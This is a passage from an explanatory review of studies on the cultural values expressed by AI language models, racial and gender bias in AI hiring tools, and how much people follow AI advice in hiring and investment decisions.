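English prompts could exaggerate the lean, so several studies have tried other languages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares seven models' answers with World Values Survey responses. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, the models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland and furthest from those of people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Asking in a country's own language brought the answers modestly closer.

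Other studies have found small or erratic effects. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that GPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, each shifted on two value dimensions between English and Chinese, and that most other comparisons showed no significant change. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 16 languages and 14 political topics, reports that the answers of models treated as politically neutral changed with the language, but the changes did not match its speakers' values. A gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another.

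*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 short scenarios instead of a survey. Each scenario offers two reasonable courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or "emancipative" (favouring personal choice and equality). The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from Russia, and had 11 of them answer in Russian as well. Switching language changed scores by only about 3 percentage points on average, and the scores of Russian-made models did not shift in any distinctive way.

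The role that Didenko and colleagues assigned to the models mattered far more. Models chose the secular or emancipative side 80% of the time when they judged somebody else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when they acted on a user's behalf. So a chatbot that seems liberal in conversation may make more conservative choices when it carries out a task.

The models' rankings changed less than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.82 between English and Russian. This is more encouraging than Nguyen and Ahmad's results and suggests that researchers can often tell strongly leaning models from weakly leaning ones even when exact scores vary. However, where Didenko and colleagues could identify the secular or emancipative option, it was nearly always the second of the two, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is. They also have no human answers to the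 scenarios, so their scores cannot show which country a model resembles.

### Asking for advice

More people ask chatbots for advice than ask them to fill in surveys. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three commercial models that were recent at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten dilemmas about matters such as an arranged marriage, a duty to ageing parents, or a disagreement with a manager. Two other AI models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from the ratings a score for the user's country, based on a related question in the World Values Survey.

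On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the country scores. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was also large for dilemmas about marriage and women's careers. On whether to challenge a manager, however, the models were slightly more deferential than expected from the survey. They also gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than Japanese survey answers would support, perhaps because of an old stereotype.

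These gaps show the direction of the lean more reliably than its size. The advice ratings and the country scores both run from 1 to 5, but a 3 for advice about a marriage may not mean the same as a 3 for a nation's views on divorce. The two AI judges also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

Comparing a model's advice in two languages avoids the first problem because it needs no survey score. When users named their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. In all three models, naming the country had a larger effect than changing the language. A user in Delhi therefore can't assume that an answer in Hindi will reflect Indian values more than one in English.

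### What happens when the question names a country

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) provide the strongest evidence that recent models know about other cultures. They tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each option, rather than to give one answer, and averaged ten such estimates. Their version of the map uses a much smaller scale than Nguyen and Ahmad's, with the average country 0.40 units from the centre.

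When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position on the map. The centre of the map was closer, at 0.40 units, so the models' default is not a neutral middle. When the question named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen).

Recent models evidently contain fairly accurate information about many countries but do not use it unless the prompt calls for it. A Nigerian who asks a general question about marriage may therefore get a Western answer from a model that could have described Nigerian opinion quite well.

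Some lean remained even when the prompt named the country. Qwen, a Chinese model, placed countries too far toward self-expression by 0.12 units, GPT by 0.09 and Claude by 0.04, while Gemini showed no such error. Average error also varied by country, from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were in East and Southeast Asia.

The models' answers were also out of date. Daryani and colleagues found that, on average, Gemini's answers best fitted survey data from 4.5 years before the latest survey, and Claude's from 7 years before. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured only about half to two-thirds of the change. In six countries, values had reversed direction at some point, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. Telling a model the year made almost no difference to its accuracy.

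### Whose values within a country

A model's answers can be close to a country's average and still be far from the views of many people there, because the average hides their disagreements. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included recent systems from the United States (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7), China (DeepSeek V4) and France (Mistral Medium 3.5).

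Wightman and colleagues score the agreement between a person and a model on each question as

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

and average the scores over all questions. On a five-point scale, being one point apart costs 0.2. The table shows some of the larger gaps, averaged over the ten models.

| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Difference in agreement |
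|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox | about 0.05 |
| Most comfortable household income | Least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

People with more education, professional jobs, or more interest in politics were also closer to the models. Muslims were further from them than any other social group. The gap between Swedes and Bulgarians was a little under half a point per question on a five-point scale, and the gap between the sexes was tiny.

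Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, to check whether countries differed only because some have more graduates or wealthy people. The differences hardly changed, so a person's country matters as well as their social position.

The pattern broadly matches who writes most of the web. The people who spend the most time online agreed with the models more than average, as one would expect if their writing fills the training data. The one exception, which Wightman and colleagues do not explain, is that the people who spend the least time online also agreed with the models more than average.

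The choice of questions may also have affected the results. The analysis included only questions that all ten models had answered, which excluded several of the most controversial ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and one of the Mistral models tended to pick the middle of the scale, which is rarely far from anyone's answer. That helps explain why they had the highest agreement scores and is a reason not to read those scores as a sign of balance.

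### How models rate individual people

A model can share a group's opinions without necessarily treating its members well. For example, it could agree closely with graduates about religion and still rank their job applications fairly. Researchers test treatment directly by giving a model two descriptions of a person that differ only in a clue to the person's race, sex or background.

Dialect can be such a clue. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict its speakers in hypothetical trials, although they said positive things about Black people when asked about them directly. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, which is long outdated. The more recent audits described below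 use names or stated identities, so they don't show whether current models still react to dialect this way.

An, Huang, Lin and Tai ran a very large test on hiring, which they summarise in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés, assigned experience, education and skills at random, and added names that suggested a sex and a race. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each résumé from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these average scores relative to equally qualified White men, and the last column shows what they would mean if an employer took forward everyone who scored at least 80:

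| Applicant | Difference in score | Change in chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

All five models favoured women, and most of them marked down Black men. An audit of race alone would have missed most of this. With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants would have scored on average just 0.07 points below White applicants, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men.

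The result is also hard to explain as models simply copying the prejudices in their training text, which would be unlikely to put Black women at the top. An and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias may have overcompensated for some groups while leaving or adding bias against others. They did not test this explanation, and all five models are now outdated.

The wording of a job advertisement can affect how models rate candidates of different sexes and races. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates who were identical apart from their stated sex or race. Women got lower ratings for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "dominant". Candidates who were not White got much lower ratings for the same job title when the advertisement asked for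 things like "seamless cultural fit" than when it promised equal opportunity.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the explicit label for sex or race was the main cause of the differences. Real applications seldom state a person's race so plainly, and the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. The experiment is best read as a warning about small models that firms run on their own computers. For the women's ratings, the job titles changed along with the wording, so the wording alone may not explain the whole effect.

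Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study in which Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by AI models with those of around 1,000 people. The tasks included deciding how much to lend a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter, and how much to donate to the founder of a charity. Both people and models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and kind. But the models also gave different amounts of money to people who differed only in age or religion, and in some cases sex.

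Older people often did better but sometimes did worse, and a trait that helped people with one model could count against them with another. Dover describes the models' biases as more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger. The university's account does not give the sizes of these effects or name the exact models, so it cannot show how large the differences are in systems that people use now.

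There is therefore much better evidence about the values recent commercial models express than about how they treat individual applicants. A recruiter who wants to know whether this year's model gives Black men lower scores would have to repeat the test with enough matched CVs to detect a difference of a third of a point on a 100-point scale.

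## How to tell whether trust is too high

Whether a recruiter trusts a model too much depends on how biased its scores are, how accurate they are otherwise, how closely the recruiter follows them, and how well the recruiter would judge the same applicants alone. Knowing that the model marks Black men down by a third of a point is therefore not enough to tell. Knowing how closely the recruiter follows the scores is not enough either, because even going halfway toward bad advice may be too much, while excellent advice can justify almost complete reliance.

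### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the advice is a number, researchers usually ask people for an estimate, show them the advice and let them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they cover:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a recruiter gives an applicant 60 points out of 100, sees that the software gives 80, and settles on 75. The recruiter has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the software's score, so the weight on that score is 0.75.

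In two recent experiments, people on average moved a little less than half the distance from their initial answer to the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) tested AI recommendations on how to invest a pension. The mean weight on the advice was 0.41, or 0.51 excluding the 77 people (nearly a fifth) who left their portfolio unchanged. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, reports average weights of 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

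Small differences between such figures mean little because they depend on the method of averaging. When the forecasting researchers gave more weight to rounds where the initial forecast and the advice were far apart, the figures rose to 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal one, which reversed their order. When the advice is close to the initial forecast, a tiny revision produces a huge ratio, so the researchers left out rounds where the two differed by less than five units.

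A weight of 0.41 is too low if the advice is excellent and too high if it is useless, so researchers cannot tell from the number alone whether people trust a system too much. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to invite an applicant, researchers can check whether the advice was right and count how often people overrelied or underrelied on it.

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. Someone who accepts every answer will be right 90 times, which may be excellent, but will also follow the system in all ten cases where it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* argues that such a person is merely complying, because appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad. The review found only 22 studies that met its criteria for measuring this. It excluded several that recorded only people's accuracy, how often they agreed with the AI, or how often they switched to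 its answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues explain that other researchers test whether a person with AI does better than a person alone, instead of counting errors. The two tests can give different results, because someone may follow AI advice much too closely and still do better than they would have without it.

### The best weight to give advice

Suppose a person and an AI system each estimate, on a 100-point scale, how well an applicant would do the job. The person's errors average zero and have variance σ_h². The AI's errors have variance σ_a² around a constant bias of b points, either too high or too low. The two sets of errors are independent.

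If the person gives the advice a weight of w, their final error is (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the AI's. The mean squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones, is

MSE = (1 − w)² σ_h² + w² (σ_a² + b²).

Raising w reduces the part that comes from the person and increases the part that comes from the AI. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−2(1 − w) σ_h² + 2w (σ_a² + b²) = 0,

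which gives the best weight,

w* = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a² + b²).

An AI's advice deserves more weight when the person's own judgment is unreliable and less when the AI is erratic or biased. Someone who believes that machines are impartial in effect assumes the AI has no bias, and so gives its advice more weight than it deserves if the AI is biased.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let σ_h = 10, σ_a = 5 and b = 10. A person who believes that b = 0 will choose a weight of 100/125 = 0.80, but the right weight is 100/225, or about 0.44. The table shows the resulting errors for this bias and for a bias of 15.

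| What the person does | MSE if b = 10 | MSE if b = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Uses the best weight (0.44 or 0.29) | 56 | 71 |
| Believes b = 0 and uses 0.80 | 84 | 164 |
| Adopts the AI's estimate outright | 125 | 250 |

With a bias of 10 points, the person gives the advice nearly twice the ideal weight and still does better than they would alone, but with a bias of 15, the same weight leaves them worse off. Under these assumptions, advice helps as long as its weight is less than twice the ideal weight, w*, so for someone who uses a weight of 0.80, it stops helping at a bias of about 11 points.

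People seem to adjust their weights in roughly the direction the formula recommends. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received AI recommendations while estimating the probability that people in photographs were over 21. They tended to give the AI more weight if they believed it was accurate, and less if they were confident in their own judgement. A participant who rated the AI's accuracy 30 percentage points higher than another gave it about 0.10 more weight.

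These adjustments help only if people's beliefs about accuracy are right. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, report three experiments in which participants checked a system's output over time. Participants thought the system was becoming less accurate when they checked how it labelled objects in images, and more accurate when they checked how it classified texts, although its accuracy never changed.

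The formula also assumes that the person and the AI make their errors independently. An American recruiter and a model trained largely on American text may both underrate a CV from Ghana because the same things are unfamiliar to both. Combining their judgements then removes less error than the formula predicts, and the recruiter may take the model's agreement as confirmation.

### When the average hides a minority

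The illustration so far has one bias for everybody, but a model may judge most people well and a few badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that b is 0 for 90% of applicants and 15 for the other 10%, and that the recruiter uses a weight of 0.80 for all of them. The mean squared error is 20 for the majority and 164 for the minority, so the average is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 164 ≈ 34.

Without AI it would be 100. Anyone who checks only the overall error will conclude that the recruiter's trust is well justified, even though the advice makes judgements of the minority much worse.

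Adjusting trust to the system's average performance barely helps. The best single weight, 0.68, lowers the average error only from 34 to 32, and the minority's error is still 125, higher than it would be without the AI. To do better, the recruiter would need a weight of 0.80 for one group and 0.29 for the other, which requires knowing how biased the system is toward each.

Developers could publish accuracy figures for each group, but people do not always object to a gap in accuracy. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people in late 2023 and early 2024 to rate hypothetical systems for detecting cancer. When participants learned that models trained separately on two races differed in accuracy, they often rated a combined system fairer if it kept the difference than if it removed it. They were less accepting when they attributed the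 gap to unbalanced data. Participants came partly from university engineering lists and data-science groups, so the general public might answer differently.

### Compared with whom?

The calculations above assume that people's errors average out to zero, which is too generous because real recruiters are biased too. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024) cites a worldwide analysis in which applicants who appeared to belong to an ethnic, racial or national minority received 29% fewer positive responses than comparable majority applicants. The main objection to treating high trust in AI as a problem is that a biased machine can still be less biased than the person it replaces.

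Suppose the recruiter in the illustration underrates a group by 15 points and the AI underrates it by 10. Alone, the recruiter has a mean squared error of 100 + 15² = 325. If the recruiter gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.80, the combined bias is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 points and the error falls to 141. Adopting the AI's estimate outright would reduce the error further, to 125, so at 0.80 the recruiter would trust the biased system too little.

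Studies of real hiring differ on whether AI is less biased than recruiters. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that recruiters did better than AI at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could look through them or go straight to searching the CV database. Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

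Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for available women by the rate for available men. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be selected, and a lower ratio means that women were less likely than men.

| Who selected the candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the suggestions and also searched | 0.854 |

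Recruiters decided when to check the suggestions, so the last two figures may differ partly because the jobs differed. Comparing candidates within the same jobs avoids this problem. Where recruiters checked the suggestions, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the candidates recruiters picked from its list had a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters partly corrected the skew in the AI's suggestions.

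Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned bias from recruiters who saw candidates' names and photographs before Jobindex removed them in 2021. However, their ratio compares the selected candidates with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job, so some of the shortfall could reflect which jobs employers advertise. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same line of work, they found that recruiters still contacted proportionally fewer women in 85% of the 87 job categories.

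*Your resume is your gatekeeper* (Pisanelli, 2022) found the opposite at an Italian firm. When recruiters chose candidates, women were 69% less likely than equally qualified men to get an interview. Automated screening shrank this gap by 43 percentage points, or almost two-thirds.

A fuller account by Pisanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, gender and work*, shows how narrow the test was. It covered 197 applications for a single post as an international sales and purchasing agent, at a firm that usually interviews about 3% of applicants. The software was a filter that accepted anyone who had a degree and spoke English and Spanish. It shortlisted more qualified people than the recruiters did, but this was almost guaranteed because "qualified" was defined by nearly the same requirements.

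Pisanelli built a second program that looked for people like those who had held the post over the previous ten years. In practice, the only requirement this added was experience running a marketing division. Neither the second program nor the recruiters selected any women. Women made up 53% of the filter's selections and 68% of all applications. Both programs applied their rules uniformly and neither had a rule about gender, but the one criterion copied from past employees was enough to exclude every woman.

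The size of the filter's advantage is uncertain. The thesis and *A Tale of Two* (Pisanelli, 2025) report an increase in women's chances of 79 percentage points, but the 2022 article reported 43 points from the same data as the thesis.

A larger American experiment shows that whether people or AI judge more fairly can depend on how fairness is measured. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) used 1,019 recorded interviews with people who had applied for technology jobs in 2024. Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the interviews separately. The AI received only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

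| | All interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Under-represented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The AI's shortlist contained more women and minority applicants than the recruiters' list, but its make-up was further from that of the applicants. The ratio used in the Danish study would be about 0.85 for the recruiters' list and 1.55 for the AI's, so the recruiters were closer to parity. The AI's choices could still be fairer if the women gave better interviews, but the shares of each group don't measure that.

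To compare the accuracy of the AI's and the recruiters' scores, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. The AI's scores predicted this about equally well for men and women, and for minority and other applicants.

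This supports the AI, though not decisively. The difference between the two predictions was only weakly significant, and the AI's score explained just 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Whether applicants find work also depends on other employers, who may share the recruiters' prejudices. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, so some of these employers may use it too. If they do, a high score could help cause the success it seems to predict.

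Consistency may account for part of the AI's advantage. The recruiters' scores drifted and became less predictive over the working day. A tired recruiter has a larger σ_h, which justifies giving more weight to outside advice even if it is somewhat biased.

In a working paper from 2023–24, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap that had disadvantaged women in their assessments. They also report that using the AI would lead to less gender diversity than using no AI only if it were substantially biased against women. That threshold is a real counterpart to the tipping point in the illustration.

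In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, half as likely to report gender discrimination. These reports measure applicants' impressions, and people who expect a machine to be impartial may be less likely to suspect it of discrimination.

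A simple filter, a system that matches CVs to vacancies and a tool that scores interviews can differ from one another as much as they differ from people, so a firm learns little about its own software from a study of somebody else's. It would learn more by having its recruiters and its software judge the same applicants separately, then comparing both sets of judgements, group by group, with how people later performed. Few firms have the records to do this. Jobindex's recruiters, for example, contacted candidates about 1.3 million times during the Danish study, but the company does not know which of them got the job.

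## What biased advice does to people's decisions

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that 21% of companies let software reject applicants on its own. Official guidance generally recommends keeping a person in the process. But a reviewer protects applicants only by disagreeing with the software when it is wrong, and experiments on hiring, investing and writing suggest that people often go along with it.

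### A shortlist with a racial bias

In 2025, Wilson and colleagues published an experiment in which Americans recruited online chose people to interview. The results cover 528 participants, who each read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two of the candidates were White men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations signalled race. The fifth résumé described experience for a different job, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

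The four serious candidates were about equally good. The researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT, had 40 other people rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings for each job. Eight of the sixteen jobs were well-paid and high-status, such as nurse practitioner or sales engineer, and the other eight were low-status, such as housekeeper or usher.

Every participant made four shortlists, the first without any help. The other three came with recommendations that participants believed were an AI system's, although the researchers had set them:

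- balanced advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate;
- moderately biased advice favoured one race about three-quarters of the time;
- severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

To make the moderate level of bias realistic, Wilson and colleagues had three open language models match résumés to job descriptions, and copied the rate at which the models preferred White candidates. They also created a version in which the advice favoured non-White candidates equally often.

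Picking three of four qualified people means taking two of one race and one of the other. The table shows how likely participants were to pick two White people and one of the other race.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Balanced | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Moderately pro-White | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Severely pro-White | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 0.25 | 0.23 |
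| Severely pro-non-White | 0.09 | 0.14 |

These figures come from the 1,526 shortlists that remained after Wilson and colleagues excluded those that included the unqualified candidate and those affected by an error in the early recommendations. Some comparisons between moderate bias and no bias were not statistically significant, though some came close, but severe bias had a large effect in both directions. Under moderate bias, participants favoured each race about as often as the AI did. For high-status jobs, they went against severely biased advice only about one time in ten.

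The 0.90 is the probability that a shortlist had a White majority, not the share of people chosen who were White. If p is that probability, the average number of White candidates on a shortlist is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. With two White candidates to choose from, each had a (1 + p)/2 chance of an interview, while each non-White candidate had a (2 − p)/2 chance. Without AI, both chances were about 75% for high-status jobs. Severely pro-White advice raised a White candidate's chance to 95% and cut an equally good non-White candidate's to 55%, which is a serious disadvantage but smaller than a reader might infer from the 0.90.

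### Why following was easy

The participants had little reason to resist the AI's advice. With four equally good candidates and about a minute to read each résumé, they had almost no basis of their own for preferring one. Under the formula for the best weight to give advice, someone in that position should rely heavily on an adviser they believe to be even slightly informative. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so it would have looked competent.

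Participants also could not easily have discovered the bias from the recommendations alone. Each saw severely biased advice only once, which is weak evidence of a pattern because an adviser that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both White candidates one time in six. An employer with records of several hundred recommendations could easily discover the bias.

The experiment therefore shows how biased software can influence the decisions of reviewers who have no strong opinion of their own. This probably happens often in real hiring, where many applicants for a job seem similar. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would reject a clearly better applicant because the software recommended someone else.

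Participants also had to choose three people, so they couldn't pick equal numbers of White and non-White candidates, and even a slight inclination to follow the AI had to appear as a majority for one race. Reviewers who could invite as many people as they liked might have added the recommended candidates to their own choices.

Few participants were likely to be professional recruiters, and most reported little or no hiring experience. Those with more experience did not respond noticeably differently to the advice. Practice may still help people who hire for a living. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters who picked from an AI system's suggestions partly corrected its skew against women. They could also search the database themselves and had more than four minutes, and the skew they faced was milder than the severe bias in the experiment.

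Professional recruiters may also be influenced before they see a shortlist. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but generative AI was helping to define job qualifications, draft interview scoring criteria and summarise what candidates had said. A recruiter might overrule an AI ranking and still judge candidates by criteria that another AI system had written.

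Some of these recruiters saw generative AI as more objective than the alternatives, while others had lost trust in applications because candidates were using AI too. Surati and colleagues found most of their interviewees by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn, and those who agreed to talk may have unusual views. Interviews also can't measure how many hiring decisions AI changed, but these suggest that an experiment on shortlists alone leaves out part of AI's influence.

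### Participants who thought little of the advice

After finishing their shortlists, participants in Wilson and colleagues' study rated the quality of the AI's recommendations and how important they were to the decision. About half called the quality good. People who rated the recommendations highly tended to make more biased choices.

However, a low opinion of the recommendations gave participants only limited protection from their influence. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, severely pro-non-White advice lowered the probability of a White majority for high-status jobs by 44.6 percentage points compared with no advice. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe advice that matched common American stereotypes (White candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status jobs) changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe advice that reversed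 the stereotypes changed them by 49.3 points.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more readily recognise a bias they already know about. That would explain why sceptical participants resisted the familiar pattern but missed the reverse. Alternatively, they may have noticed the reversed pattern and approved of it, perhaps because they wanted to give non-White candidates a better chance at good jobs. The researchers did not ask participants to explain their choices.

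The ratings are also hard to interpret because participants gave them after making their choices. People who had just followed the AI may call its advice good to justify doing so, and people who want to seem independent may call it unimportant. Wilson and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

They also tested whether taking an implicit association test, which employers commonly use in training on unconscious bias, would help. In this test, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when "White" shares a key with "high status" than when "Black" does, researchers infer that the person associates White people more strongly with status. Participants took the test before choosing candidates in half of the experiment's conditions and afterwards in the other half.

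Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, it raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates by about 13 percentage points. The preference for Asian candidates changed in low-status jobs instead, falling by a similar amount.

The evidence for this is weaker than the 13-point change may suggest. The order of the tasks significantly altered the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's test scores did not predict their choices either. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a reminder about stereotypes might work as well as the test. The result also concerns how stereotypical the choices were in general, and does not establish that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. A participant could favour Black candidates more often for high-status jobs and still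 be influenced just as much by the software's recommendations.

### The same question with a human adviser

Wilson and colleagues did not include a human adviser. Their participants may have followed the AI because they thought it was impartial, but they might have followed a colleague's recommendations just as closely. To find out, researchers need to compare AI and human advisers, and most recent studies that do this concern money.

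Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, published three such experiments in November 2026. Antipov (2026) describes them in a Russian news article, *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). More than 1,250 people did investment tasks in which they could win or lose real money. The researchers first asked whether participants would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person.

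Participants then studied an investment and decided provisionally how much to put in. A randomly assigned adviser, human or AI, recommended an amount, and participants could revise theirs. In all three experiments, they took AI advice into account about as much as human advice. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations.

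An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), gives more detail about what are probably the first two experiments. The experiments had 138 and 578 participants, who invested over 32 and 26 rounds respectively. The average weight of advice in the first was 0.43, meaning that participants on average moved a little less than halfway from their own figure to the adviser's. The preference for humans was slight, at 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human.

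However, the poster also reports that participants with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred. A mild dislike of AI advice seems to make little difference to how people use it, but a strong one may matter. Most participants only mildly favoured human advisers, so an average over all of them would barely reflect the few who felt strongly.

Participants did not move further toward AI advice than toward human advice, though they might have been expected to if they trusted machines more for seeming impartial. But people could believe that an AI financial adviser has no commission to earn and still doubt that it understands the market, and the effects of these two beliefs might cancel out. Musso and Kappes did not examine how accurate the AI's advice was, so the experiments can't establish whether participants relied on it too much.

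*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The researchers think this is because people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, because the results distracted them from the quality of the advice.

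ChatGPT and the professional each gave their own recommendations, so ChatGPT may have been more persuasive because its advice was better or clearer. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts instead varied the label, giving 384 people investment advice presented as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants gave more weight to the advice labelled as human, but only when it recommended investing less than they had planned.

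The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that also favours human advisers, finding a strong "human superiority effect". The analysis separates people who only evaluate advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it. Its conclusion seems to conflict with Musso and Kappes's results, and the kind of advice may explain the difference. Governments and companies now use AI to give advice on many subjects besides investment, and people may want human advice more on some of them than on others.

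Pooled averages can also hide differences between people. *谁更听信AI?* ("Who listens to AI more?"), a Chinese study of personality and advice, found that people who worry a lot about being rejected by others were more likely to adopt AI advice than human advice. Their use of AI advice rose with this anxiety, while their use of human advice hardly changed. The researchers suggest that such people may like AI advice because it seems objective and poses no social threat. The lack of social threat could be enough on its own, since a machine's opinion carries little risk of rejection whether or not it is biased.

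### Telling people whose side the adviser is on

Giving people a reason to doubt impartiality is a more direct test of its role. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* with a chatbot that promoted one of two imaginary index funds. The online experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

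The four job candidates were equally good, but one of the two funds was clearly the wrong choice, because both tracked the same index and the other paid more in every possible outcome. *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (Evidence Investor, 2026) reports that the share of people who chose the better fund fell from 64% to 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one, and rose by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better one.

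This result helps answer a doubt about the hiring experiment, where participants lost nothing by following the AI because any three of the four qualified candidates were an equally good choice. In the fund experiment, people followed the chatbot to a fund that was worse whatever happened to the market. Many evidently found the funds hard to compare, though, since 36% chose the wrong one even before the chatbot gave misleading advice. People who can't work out an answer alone have more use for advice from any source.

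Greubel and colleagues told some participants that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their decision. The chatbot influenced these participants as much as it influenced those who weren't told. If people had been following its advice because they thought it was neutral, the disclosure should have reduced its influence. This is the best available evidence against the idea that people follow biased advice mainly because they think a machine is impartial.

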